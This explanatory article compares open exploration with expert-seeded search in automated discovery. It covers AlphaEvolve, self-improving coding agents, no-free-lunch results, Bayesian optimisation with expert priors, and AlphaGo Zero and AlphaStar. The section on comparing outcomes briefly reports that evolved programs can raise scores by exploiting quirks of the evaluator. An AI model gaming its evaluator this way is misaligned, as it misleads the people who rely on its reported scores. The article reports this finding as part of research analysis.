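# Open exploration versus expert-seeded search in automated discovery and AI self-improvement

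## What are open exploration and expert-seeded search?

Automated discovery is the use of computer search to find things that people would otherwise have to work out, such as a faster algorithm, a mathematical construction, a molecule or a better way to train an AI model. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice back to DENDRAL, a 1960s project that inferred molecular structures with heuristics written for that one task, and to the BACON systems of the 1980s, which searched data for numerical laws that scientists already knew. In most current systems, a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text and computer code, writes the candidate solutions.

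In open exploration, people specify the problem and the test a solution must pass, but not which methods to try. In expert-seeded search, they also supply their own knowledge, before or during the run. This knowledge, called the expert seed, may be an idea, a working program, advice, a list of criteria, a known failure or a worked example. A good seed can greatly reduce trial and error, but it can also keep the search close to what people already believed, making it less likely to find something new.

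### The discovery loop

Both kinds of search use the same loop, which *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) describes. A search algorithm picks some earlier candidates and passes them to the proposer, now usually a language model, which uses them to produce the next candidate. An evaluator then scores the new candidate, and most systems store it in an archive that later rounds draw from. The evaluator can be a measurement, a proof checker, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) or a judge. The search harness is the program around the proposer that controls what goes into the model's prompt, which candidates to keep and how to use the evaluation budget, meaning the number of candidates or the computing time available to the search.

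Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, explain the idea by comparing it with ordinary local search. Their example is finding a graph, a set of points joined by edges, with 50 points and as many edges as possible but no triangles or cycles of length four. The usual method starts from a random graph, adds or removes an edge, keeps the change if the score rises, and stops when no such change helps. FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, search in a similar way, but they change programs that generate graphs instead of changing the graphs directly. Each step takes far more computation, because it calls a language model instead of changing one edge. But the search can need thousands of times fewer candidates, and it favors objects that have a short description in code, as many elegant mathematical objects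 do.

### One pass through AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) illustrates a single pass with a program that trains an image classifier. Before the run, a user writes a complete program, which can be crude, and puts comment lines around the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change. AlphaEvolve leaves the rest unchanged. The user also writes an evaluation function that runs the program and returns one or more scores, where higher is better. The pass then goes as follows.

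1. The controller draws one program from the archive as the parent, along with others as inspiration. In the illustration the parent classifies 86.2% of images correctly and an earlier program 79.6%.
2. The controller builds a prompt from those programs and their scores, the rules for writing edits, and a request for a new idea. Any background that the user has supplied, such as equations or research papers, goes in too.
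3. The language model returns edits, each pairing a block of old code with its replacement. Here the edits double the network's building blocks from three to six and swap the optimiser (the rule that updates the network during training) for a variant that discourages large weights.
4. The controller applies the edits to the parent, which yields a child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child. Users can put the tests in order of difficulty, so that a weak child fails early and cheaply.
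6. The child and its scores go into the archive. AlphaEvolve's archive borrows from MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best candidate of each kind instead of only the best overall, and from island models, in which several populations evolve mostly apart. Both make it harder for an early success to crowd out everything else.

A full run repeats this thousands of times. The system's best-known product is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs when applied recursively. When Novikov and colleagues removed the archive and gave the model the same initial program every time, results got worse on both matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem, so building on earlier attempts helped on at least those two tasks.

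For many mathematical problems, the evolved program searches for an answer rather than writing one down directly. It has a fixed time limit, perhaps 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of fast trials.

### Where expert knowledge enters

Experts can add knowledge to this loop in five places: the starting solution, the space of allowed candidates, the advice and literature in the prompt, the evaluator, and the workflow the harness follows.

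The expert's contribution is easiest to see in the starting solution. For most of their matrix results, Novikov and colleagues began with a simple program built around a standard gradient-based method. For some matrix sizes, they added their own ideas to that program, such as randomness in its evaluation function, and found that this could further improve performance.

The choice of which candidates to allow can matter more than how a system searches among them. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this on an inequality from Fourier analysis for which AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. They also reached 0.3521, both with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same type, and with two much simpler methods. They then reformulated the problem so that the programs searched a larger class of functions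 that was easier to optimise over. All three methods then reached 0.3482 on the same budget of $20 each, so the reformulation lowered the bound more than ten times as far as the earlier searching had. This seed widened the search, although people tend to think of expert knowledge as narrowing it.

Experts give advice through the prompt. On a different inequality, whose published bound was 1.50992, Georgiev and colleagues described to AlphaEvolve a known trick for choosing the direction in which to adjust a candidate function. The system then produced search methods that lowered the bound to 1.5032. Earlier AlphaEvolve work had already reached 1.5053, so the trick may account for only part of the gain. Retrieved papers can also be added to the prompt, but Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey, *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, that relying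 heavily on them can pull ideas toward topics the literature already covers well.

The evaluator contains knowledge about what counts as progress. In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues searched for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another. The search was faster and got better results when they scored the distances between cylinders than when they counted touching cylinders. A count gives a near miss the same score as a hopeless arrangement. In fields without such a clear measure, experts may write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a judge to apply.

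The prescribed workflow is the easiest seed to overlook. Whoever writes the harness usually decides in advance which earlier candidates return to the prompt and how the search divides its effort. Farahbakhsh and colleagues count these decisions as human knowledge too, and they built AgentDiscover to avoid most of them. Its coding agent (a language model with tools for writing and running code) looks up past attempts in a database, runs its own experiments and picks the next direction. On eleven mathematical and systems tasks, AgentDiscover matched or beat every rival that used the same model. However, people designed the database, and the server still sends the agent a steering message after every submission.

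Researchers still disagree about how much a clever harness helps. Gideoni and colleagues drew programs from a language model independently and kept the best one, without any evolution. This matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems at the same cost. Showing the model a few randomly chosen earlier programs that worked did so on six. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the exact counts deserve little weight, but the result casts doubt on the view that the harness accounts for most of the success.

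### When the candidate is the AI itself

The loop becomes self-improvement when the candidate is part of the AI system that runs it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a single coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the harness picks an agent from the archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. The agent analyses the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its own code. The new version takes a set of coding tests and joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit a codebase. Scores rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

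Zhang and colleagues call this open-ended exploration, and in one sense it is, since nobody listed the features to try. But people wrote the first agent, chose the benchmarks, and set rules, which the agents could not edit, for selecting parents and keeping the archive. They also left the underlying language model unchanged throughout. The design assumes that an agent that scores better on coding tests will be better at modifying itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper on evolving optimisers, points to later systems, including Hyperagents, in which the modification procedure can also change.

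The candidate can also be a training method. The evaluator may then have to train a model and measure the result, or time part of the training process. Novikov and colleagues timed part of the process when they used AlphaEvolve, with Gemini models as proposers, to search for a better rule for dividing up a matrix calculation used in training Gemini. The new rule made that calculation 23% faster on average than the experts' rule had, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The researchers describe such gains as moderate and say the feedback loop takes months.

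### Why no search is fully unseeded

Training puts much of the published literature into a language model before any search begins, so pretraining is itself a seed. In older evolutionary methods, people wrote the mutation rules by hand, but AlphaEvolve relies on what Novikov and colleagues call the model's "world knowledge" to make sensible changes to a program.

That makes some results hard to interpret. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a four-dimensional space over a finite field. Although nobody had given it the relevant paper, it produced a construction that, after trivial changes of variable, matched a published one exactly outside a three-dimensional subspace. They took this as a great example of the system finding deep structure. It may have been, but the paper may also have been in the model's training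 data, and we can't tell from the construction alone whether the system discovered the structure or recalled it.

Withholding papers during the run also does little to remove the seed. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) had Claude Opus 5 build simple reference solutions for nine published tasks with progressively less context. The median score was 0.88 with the full paper and its data, 0.83 after the first removal of paper text, and 0.17 without the training data. The model may have already known the subject, or it may have worked out a method from the data. Either way, a search without access to the literature is not the same as a search without expert knowledge.

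Someone also chose the problem and the score. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve improved the record, and advised on how to formulate them. Bäuerle and colleagues watched 11 other mathematicians keep revising their problem statements as results came in. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that current systems have only a "confined form of open-endedness", because the most important parts stay outside the loop.

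"Unseeded" is therefore a matter of degree, and a comparison is hard to interpret unless the researchers specify which seed they removed. For example, Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on packing 26 circles into a square to maximise the sum of their radii. The system's usual prompt gives the best known sum, suggests mixing circle sizes and recommends a software package for the optimisation. With that prompt, all three runs reached the bound that ShinkaEvolve's developers had reported. With a minimal prompt, one of three did. Three runs per prompt are too few to estimate the size of the effect. More importantly, the minimal-prompt runs kept the same starting program, evaluator, harness and pretrained models, so the experiment tested the removal of advice, not open exploration as a whole.

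Practical projects tend to combine seeds, which makes it harder to tell how much each one contributed. The AlphaEvolve workflow in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a project to speed up computing on encrypted data, begins with expert-guided instructions, an initial piece of code and an evaluator.

### Four outcomes to compare

A seed can help in one respect and hurt in another, so it is necessary to keep four outcomes apart.

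Time to a first useful result is how long the search takes to produce something that meets a threshold set in advance, such as the best published bound. Researchers can measure that time in candidates, money or hours, and the choice can change how methods rank. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve took about ten hours per problem, while the simple methods of Gideoni and colleagues took one to three.

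The best result at a fixed budget is the highest score the search reaches before the candidates or computing time run out. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of 100 steps each. The typical run found its best program about three quarters of the way through on mathematical problems and about halfway through on programming-contest problems, so a comparison stopped early could easily favor a search that starts fast but finishes with a lower score.

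Novelty is whether the finding, or the mechanism behind it, is new, and to whom. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Discovery Models* that a result can be a discovery for the system that made it but a rediscovery for the scientific community. Scores are a poor guide to novelty because, as Pelleriti and colleagues show, a better score can come from a new algorithmic structure, but also from retuning an old method, recombining ideas already in the model, or exploiting quirks of the evaluator. In their runs, about 30% of the added lines of code were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same search.

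A discovered method transfers if it works on data, models or domains that were not used in the search. The least demanding test of transfer uses new test cases for the same task, and methods can fail even that. On one contest problem, Pelleriti and colleagues found that ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the contest's private tests. OpenEvolve, another open-source system, gained 1,606 points on the same private tests.

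## When does a seed save time, and when does it cost time?

An expert seed changes how often a search tries each kind of candidate, so it can shorten the time needed to find one kind and lengthen the time needed to find another.

### Waiting for the first success

If each trial succeeds with the same probability p, regardless of earlier trials, the first success takes 1/p trials on average. Rolling a six with a die, for example, takes six throws on average.

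Suppose a search could find two useful designs, a familiar one and a better, unfamiliar one. Open exploration finds the familiar design with probability 1/1,000 per trial and the unfamiliar one with probability 1/5,000. A seed that points toward known designs raises the first probability to 1/20 and lowers the second to 1/500,000.

| How the search spends its trials | Expected wait for the familiar design | Expected wait for the unfamiliar design | Chance of the unfamiliar design within 1,000 trials |
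|---|---|---|---|
| All open | 1,000 | 5,000 | 18% |
| All seeded | 20 | 500,000 | 0.2% |
| Half open, half seeded | about 39 | about 9,900 | 10% |
| One tenth open, the rest seeded | about 22 | about 46,000 | 2% |

The seed makes the familiar design 50 times faster to find and the unfamiliar one 100 times slower. A team that stops at the first useful result will notice only the time saved, because it has a working design after about 20 trials and can't tell from its records that a better one has become almost impossible to find.

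Whether a seed that shortens the wait for one design lengthens the wait for the other depends on where its extra probability comes from. In the example, open exploration spends 99.88% of its trials on candidates that are neither design. If the seed took its extra probability only from those candidates, it could shorten one wait without lengthening the other. Gideoni and colleagues' reformulation of the Fourier inequality, which widened the search, was probably closer to this case.

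### Splitting the trials

People often don't know in advance which design they should be looking for, so it makes sense to split the trials between the two methods. If each trial uses one of the methods at random, with equal chances, its probability of success is the average of the two methods' probabilities, (p₁ + p₂)/2. That average is at least half the larger probability, so the expected wait is at most twice that of the better method alone.

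In the example, splitting trials evenly between seeded search and open exploration takes about 19 more trials than seeded search alone on the familiar design, and about 490,000 fewer on the unfamiliar one. For any split, if open exploration gets a share s of the trials, the expected wait is at most 1/s times what open exploration would need alone. With one tenth of the trials reserved for open exploration, even a bad seed can make the expected wait at most ten times as long as open exploration alone.

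Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, makes the argument with running times instead of probabilities. If algorithms A and B run side by side, each at half speed, until either has the answer, the total time is twice what the faster one would take at full speed. This version works without independent trials or a constant p, as long as each algorithm proceeds exactly as it would have done alone.

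The formula 1/p for the expected wait requires independent attempts, but in the discovery loop each candidate descends from earlier ones, so the chance of success changes during the run. It can rise as the archive collects partial solutions. It can also drop close to zero if the search keeps returning to the same few ideas, or if the problem is deceptive, so that following the score leads away from the goal. Two searches that start with the same chance of success can therefore have very different waits.

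The factor of two still holds for dependent trials if the open and seeded searches keep separate archives and take turns. It can fail if they share an archive, because seeded candidates tend to score well early and the harness picks them as parents. The "open" half of the budget soon goes into refining the expert's idea. Sharing can also help if one search supplies a part that the other lacks, but the guarantee no longer applies.

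A deadline causes a different problem. If a method needs 1,000 trials of accumulated progress and the whole budget is 1,000, an even split gives it only 500 and may end with nothing. The bound limits the waiting time, but it doesn't guarantee how good the best result will be at a fixed budget.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem of Wolpert and Macready rules out, in one precise sense, a search method that does well on every problem without seeds or splits. The theorem applies to a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores, where each way of assigning scores to candidates is one problem. It also assumes that a search never tests the same candidate twice, as *Free Lunch or No Free Lunch* (2012) notes about the original 1997 paper. Averaged over all these problems with equal weight, every search method performs equally well.

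A small example shows why. Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, can each score 0 or 1, which makes eight possible problems. If a search tests A and gets a 1, four problems remain possible, and B and C each score 1 in two of them. The same is true of the other four problems if A scores 0. Testing A therefore doesn't help the search choose between B and C, and no rule for choosing does better on average than any other. The same holds with more candidates and more possible scores.

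*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) gives a starker example. In a search for low values, a method that always moves uphill beats one that always moves downhill on "as many" problems as it loses, when each problem is weighted by the size of the win or loss.

Some search methods may still be better than others on real problems, and expert knowledge may still help. In most of the problems in the average, the score of one candidate doesn't help predict the score of a similar one. Real problems are usually more regular, which is why small changes to a working program are worth trying. Wolpert treats the equal weighting as a mathematical tool and doesn't claim that it describes the world. In his account, a method's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems that people actually give it.

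The theorem's conditions are also narrow. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that no similar theorem holds for functions of real numbers, except in a few extreme cases. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* works out the conditions under which other weightings of problems would make all methods equal, and finds that we can't expect the weightings found in practice to meet them.

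However, Wolpert also argues that showing real problems are not spread evenly over all possible ones does not show which method suits them. Someone who defends a seed still has to argue that it fits the kind of problem being solved. Records of earlier searches could supply evidence, and Wolpert suggests training a model on them to predict which method will do best. But he adds that learning from records has its own no-free-lunch theorem. For example, the past success of expert hints in circuit design supports using hints in drug design only if the two kinds of problem are alike in the relevant ways.

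### Search with almost no domain knowledge

Levin search, also called universal search, is at the opposite extreme from expert seeding. Leonid Levin published it in 1973. It extends Hutter's side-by-side argument from two algorithms to all possible programs. Infinitely many programs can't have equal shares of the computing time, so Levin search gives a program that is l bits long a share of 2^(−l). A 10-bit program gets about a thousandth of the time and a 20-bit program about a millionth.

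In practice, the search sets a total time limit, runs every program for its share of that limit, and checks each output. If no output solves the problem, it doubles the limit and starts again. If some program of l bits solves the problem in t steps, the search will find a solution within about 2^l × t steps, as *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains. The even split between two methods is the smallest case of this rule, since naming one of two methods takes one bit, which makes the slowdown 2^1.

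This bound is remarkable because the search requires no prior knowledge of what a solution looks like, but the bound is nearly useless except on small problems. For a solution 100 bits long, about a dozen characters of text, the slowdown is a factor of roughly 10^30. A computer running a billion steps per second could need 40 trillion years, even if the solution itself took a single step to run. Hutter says that the method is not applicable in this form and that it also requires a fast way to check answers.

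Even Levin search contains some human knowledge, because someone chose the programming language, which determines which programs are short, and wrote the checker. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* presents a more general version, in which program q gets a share P(q) of the search time that need not depend on its length. The slowdown is then 1/P(q), which has the same form as the wait in the invented example. A seed amounts to a change in P. The practical variants that Hutter describes make such changes by using a carefully chosen language, reusing parts of earlier solutions, and tackling easy problems before hard ones.

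Silva's (2026) preprint, *The program is still there*, puts an upper limit on how much a seed can save in searches that learn about a candidate only from its score. These searches are hard when several parts of a program must all change together before the score changes. If ten parts must change, and each has seven alternatives to its current value, the search may have to score about 280 million combinations in the worst case. A person can reformulate the problem so that fewer parts depend on one another, but Silva proves that each bit of knowledge in the reformulation can at most halve the number of candidates left to score. By the same reasoning, a seed that makes a design 50 times easier to find must contain at least 5.6 bits of relevant knowledge.

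The proof holds only under strict conditions, including that the problem has a single solution and that the score reveals only whether a candidate reproduces the target exactly. Many real scores also reward partial progress, and Silva notes that such problems are easier than his worst case. A program can also avoid the worst-case search time by working out part of the solution from the data, without using the score. Silva's own system does this for some integer sequences, which makes its search much faster, but it then misses every solution that its inference method can't construct.

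### Seeds that fade

A split budget keeps part of the search free of the seed throughout. Alternatively, the seed can dominate early and lose influence as results come in. *πBO* (Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) does this for Bayesian optimisation, a method for problems where each trial takes a lot of time or resources, such as choosing the settings for training a neural network.

After every trial, a Bayesian optimiser fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts how good each untested setting would be and how uncertain that prediction is. An acquisition function combines the two into a single score, and the optimiser tests the setting with the highest one. In πBO, the expert also supplies a belief π(x), a probability distribution over where the best setting x lies. At trial n, πBO multiplies the acquisition score by

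π(x)^(β/n)

where the user picks β to express confidence in the belief. Take β = 10 and a setting with a belief weight of 0.1, compared with one whose weight is 1. At trial 10 the factor is 0.1, so the setting needs ten times the acquisition score of its rival to win. The factor rises to 0.32 at trial 20 and about 0.79 at trial 100. By then the expert's opinion matters only when the two scores are close.

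Hvarfner and colleagues prove that a bad belief does no lasting harm. Under standard assumptions about the smoothness of the function, the worst-case loss at trial n (the gap between the best result so far and the true optimum) is at most C times the bound for ordinary Bayesian optimisation, where

C = (largest value of π / smallest value of π)^(β/n)

C approaches 1 as n grows, but the guarantee is weaker early on, especially if the belief is narrow. For β = 10, C at trial 100 is 1.26 if the belief is ten times stronger at its peak than at its lowest point, and about 16 if it is a trillion times stronger. The theorem covers good and bad beliefs alike, so we need the experiments to tell whether a good one saves time.

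Hvarfner and colleagues tested πBO on a standard mathematical function and two simulated tuning tasks, with three kinds of belief about where the optimum lay. The strong belief was narrow and close to the true optimum, the weak one was ten times wider, and the wrong one was as narrow as the strong one but centred on the worst point in the space. With the strong and weak beliefs, πBO's loss was up to ten times smaller than an ordinary optimiser's over 100 trials. With the wrong belief, πBO started badly but recovered to about the same loss as the ordinary optimiser.

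The ordinary optimiser also had the expert's best guess among its starting points, but it often failed to improve much on those points, even when the guess was good. This suggests a seed can help more as a lasting influence on the search than as a place to begin. However, larger values of β gave better results with good beliefs but slower recovery from bad ones.

The largest savings came from an image-classification task, where πBO did better after 4 trials than ordinary Bayesian optimisation did after 50, which Hvarfner and colleagues report as a 12.5-fold speedup. On a medical image task the speedup was 2.5-fold. The beliefs were centred on published default settings, which the programs' developers had chosen through earlier tuning. The seed therefore contained the results of a previous search, and the speedups don't count the work that search took. The saving is real for someone who can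 download the defaults, but it does not measure the value of an expert's unaided judgment.

### Newer ways to limit a bad belief

πBO fades on a fixed schedule, whether the belief is turning out to be right or wrong. In the experiments Hvarfner and colleagues set β to a tenth of the planned number of trials, so the exponent was still 0.1 at the end of every run. Researchers have since tried several changes.

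PriMO, a method for problems with several goals described in *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (2025), reduces the influence of the expert's belief faster. DynaBO, described by Fehring, Wever and colleagues in *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), tests each belief before using it. It compares the region the expert suggests with the region around the best setting so far, and rejects the belief if the statistical model predicts that the suggested region is much less promising. DynaBO accepts new beliefs at any point in the run and reduces the influence of each according to its age.

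Whether DynaBO needed this test depended on the statistical model. Fehring and colleagues gave the optimisers deliberately misleading seeds and 500 trials to recover. With a Gaussian process, the usual choice, both πBO and DynaBO recovered without the test, but with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, DynaBO needed it. So even if a bad seed's influence fades in the long run, it may not fade within a realistic budget.

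On one language-model task, the test often accepted misleading beliefs. On two others it rejected good ones too often, so DynaBO trailed πBO until the expert supplied a second belief. DynaBO did better overall, but it received several beliefs per run and πBO can take only one, so part of its lead may come from the extra information. Fehring and colleagues also generated all the beliefs artificially, and real experts may be wrong in less obvious ways.

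*DisCoMBO* (Seng, Wittelsbach and Kersting, 2026) argues that this sort of reweighting gives only "blurred" guidance. Before each trial, its optimiser chooses at random whether to use the expert's belief, and the probability of using it shrinks with every trial. This is close to a split budget in which the seeded share declines over time. DisCoMBO also rejects suggestions that fit poorly with what the good results so far have in common. This filter could reject a correct hint about an unusual region, where an expert might be most useful.

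Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026), in *HapBO*, drop the fading altogether and limit the belief's strength instead. A language model turns the expert's written description into a belief between 0 and 1 for every setting, and the optimiser multiplies the acquisition score by

(1 − α) + α π(x)

Here α is the level of trust, which can't exceed 0.9, so the factor never drops below 0.1. A belief that gives the true optimum no weight can therefore raise the worst-case bound on the loss by a factor of at most ten. A belief that gives the optimum a weight of 0.5 raises the bound by a factor of at most 1.8, and one that gives it full weight doesn't raise the bound, however wrong it is elsewhere. The minimum of 0.1 plays a similar role to the one-tenth reserve in the invented example.

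Whether to cap or to fade depends on how many trials are available. πBO's penalty for a bad belief eventually disappears, but for the very narrow belief described earlier, C stays above ten until trial 120. A cap gives better protection in a run of 20 or 50 trials, and many experimenters can't run more than that. Giroux and colleagues report the lowest overall loss on 40 tuning tasks, and improvements within 12 to 20 trials on two practical problems, nerve stimulation in rats and solar power plant design.

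All these methods can only change the order in which a search tries candidates it can already produce. If a seed has left a whole class of designs out of the search space, letting the seed fade does not help, because the underlying search can't reach those designs either. Yu and colleagues similarly distinguish exploration, which tests uncertain candidates within reach, from discovery, which extends what the search can reach. Their system uses a language model to propose new kinds of candidate and a statistical model, fitted to measured results, to choose which to test. When they designed molecules with several desired properties, the combined system scored about 62% higher than the language model alone and 63% higher than Bayesian optimisation alone on a measure of how well the best molecules balanced those properties. The seed here is what the language model learned in training. It adds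 candidates to the search, and the measurements determine how far to trust them.

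## What happened when game-playing systems gave up human examples?

Between 2015 and 2017, DeepMind built several versions of a program for the board game Go. The early versions learned from human games, but the last and strongest version used none. Much of the argument about expert seeds goes back to that result. A later DeepMind system for the video game StarCraft II supports using human examples, because it played very badly without them.

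### From expert games to self-play

AlphaGo, the first of the Go programs, used two neural networks: a policy network that gave each possible move a probability, and a value network that estimated who would win from a given position. The developers first trained the policy network to imitate top amateurs, using 100,000 of their games, according to Quanta Magazine (2017). They then improved it by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays and adjusts itself to win more often. During a game, AlphaGo looked ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which follows promising lines of play move by move. The human games therefore seeded the policy network, the proposer in this search, so moves that experts rarely played got little of the search. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

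AlphaGo Zero started from a single network with random settings. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe its four-step training loop in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, and it tends to choose the move that the search visited most.
2. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, which gives a result z of +1 or −1 for each side.
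3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities p come closer to the search's probabilities π, and its predicted result v comes closer to z.
4. The new network takes over the self-play if it wins more than 55% of 400 games against the current best.

In step 3, the training minimises

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third discourages large values of the network's weights θ. The loop works because the network usually finds better moves when it searches ahead than when it doesn't, so it can keep learning from a somewhat stronger version of itself. The developers also added random noise to the move probabilities so that the search could still try moves to which the network had given very low probabilities.

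### How much the human games had been worth

Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict human moves. It played better at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. On a set of professional games, the human-trained network still predicted 54.3% of moves correctly, against 49.0% for the self-taught one after three days and 51.3% for a larger version after 40 days. The self-taught program played better despite predicting professionals' moves less accurately, which suggests that it had learned a different way to play. The paper also says the human-trained network predicted winners better, but its table lists a larger error for that network, 0.207 against 0.177.

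However, the human-trained network never practised against itself, so the experiment compared imitation with self-play. It did not test whether human games are a bad starting point for self-play.

The result that made headlines has a similar problem. After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Satinder Singh, a computer scientist quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), took this to suggest that reinforcement learning can do much better than systems that rely on human expertise. But the two programs also had different network designs. When Silver and colleagues tested the designs separately, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

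AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it had the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero but began by imitating human games. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero, rated 5,185, beat Master, rated 4,858, by 89 games to 11. But Master also used handcrafted features and fast simulated playouts, so we can't tell from the match how much of the gap came from the human games. Master had also beaten top professionals 60–0, so starting from human games didn't limit it to human level.

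The self-play games also show that a search with no human examples can arrive at familiar ideas. Three hours into training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. Over the three days it found at least five joseki, standard corner sequences from professional play, including the "small avalanche" and the "knight's move pincer". At 47 hours its most frequent corner sequence was the 3-3 invasion, which is also common among professionals, but it later played a previously unknown variation more often. Human beginners learn early about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

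Silver and colleagues report that training without human examples took just a few hours longer than training with them, though the three-day run generated 4.9 million games.

### One method for three games

AlphaGo Zero still contained some knowledge of Go. Silver and colleagues list the exact rules, a scoring method, a network shaped to the board's grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied one method to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

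According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero became stronger than the leading programs in chess, shogi and Go. It did slightly better at Go than AlphaGo Zero, although it did not use the board's symmetries. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its learned judgment made up for a much smaller search. The same method worked in all three games, but AlphaZero had to be trained separately for each because skill at one did not transfer to the others.

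### Why StarCraft II was different

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy every building their opponent owns. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe AlphaStar, which reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players after 44 days of training. It learned from 971,000 recorded human games before playing against copies of itself.

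AlphaGo Zero chose among at most 362 moves each turn, and its training games lasted at most 722 moves. AlphaStar had about 10^26 possible choices at each step and made thousands of them in a ten-minute game, without seeing everything its opponent was doing. A finished game of Go always has a winner, so even two random players produce a win and a loss to learn from, and AlphaGo Zero's search gave its network a better target at every move. AlphaStar had no such search, and its only reward from the game itself was for the final result. Random play would seldom produce a win to learn from, because players acting at random seldom manage to destroy a whole base.

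The more correct decisions a strategy requires, the less likely random play is to find it. Suppose a strategy works only if a player makes 20 particular decisions correctly. If random play gets each one right one time in ten, the strategy appears once in 10^20 games. If a player that imitates people gets each one right nine times in ten, it appears about once in eight games.

The scores can also lead the search away from a good strategy. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. When it first tries aircraft, it will lose more games than usual, so training discourages using them before the agent can learn to do it well.

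AlphaStar's developers therefore used human games in three ways. They started the agent from a network that imitated people, penalised it throughout training when its action probabilities differed from that network's, and rewarded it during part of training for following strategies taken from human games. They added these methods one at a time to see what each contributed.

| Use of human games | Test rating (Elo) |
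|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitating network | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for departing from that network | 1,400 |
| The same, plus human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts scores 0, and the game's own "Very Easy" bot, the weakest real opponent, scores 418. Without human games, the agent scored closer to the inactive bot.

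In the middle rows, reinforcement learning from a human starting point gained only 84 points over plain imitation, and adding the continuing penalty gained another 380. The seed helped more as a lasting influence than as a starting point, as the expert beliefs did in πBO, although those beliefs fade and AlphaStar's penalty stayed in place throughout training.

This experiment used one map, one pairing of StarCraft's three playable races, and 10 billion steps of training. The full system processed about 50,000 steps per second for each agent. At that rate, 10 billion steps take a little over two days. The ablation is good evidence that human games save an enormous amount of time, but it can't show how well an agent trained without them would play after 44 days, or after ten times as long.

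### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the long run matters most. He claims that researchers have often tried to build their knowledge into AI systems, and that this has always helped in the short term. In the long run, he says, progress has levelled off or the built-in knowledge has even held it back, and the breakthrough has eventually come from an opposing approach that uses more computation for search and learning.

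Sutton's explanation is that the cost of computation falls exponentially, but researchers plan as if the amount available were fixed. If it were, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period than a typical project, much more computation becomes available, and general methods can use it. A system could in principle combine human knowledge with general methods, but Sutton says that time spent on one is taken from the other, and that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder to scale.

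His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. A program using massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. In the 1970s, statistical methods for speech recognition outperformed systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. He concludes that people should build only methods of discovery into AI systems: "We want AI agents that can discover like we can".

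The Go results fit this pattern well, including the early lead of the human-trained network. Chess fits less neatly, because strong chess programs before AlphaZero combined search with a lot of game-specific engineering, and *Learning to Play* notes that this conventional approach had worked well. The StarCraft II results are consistent with Sutton's second claim but do not test the third.

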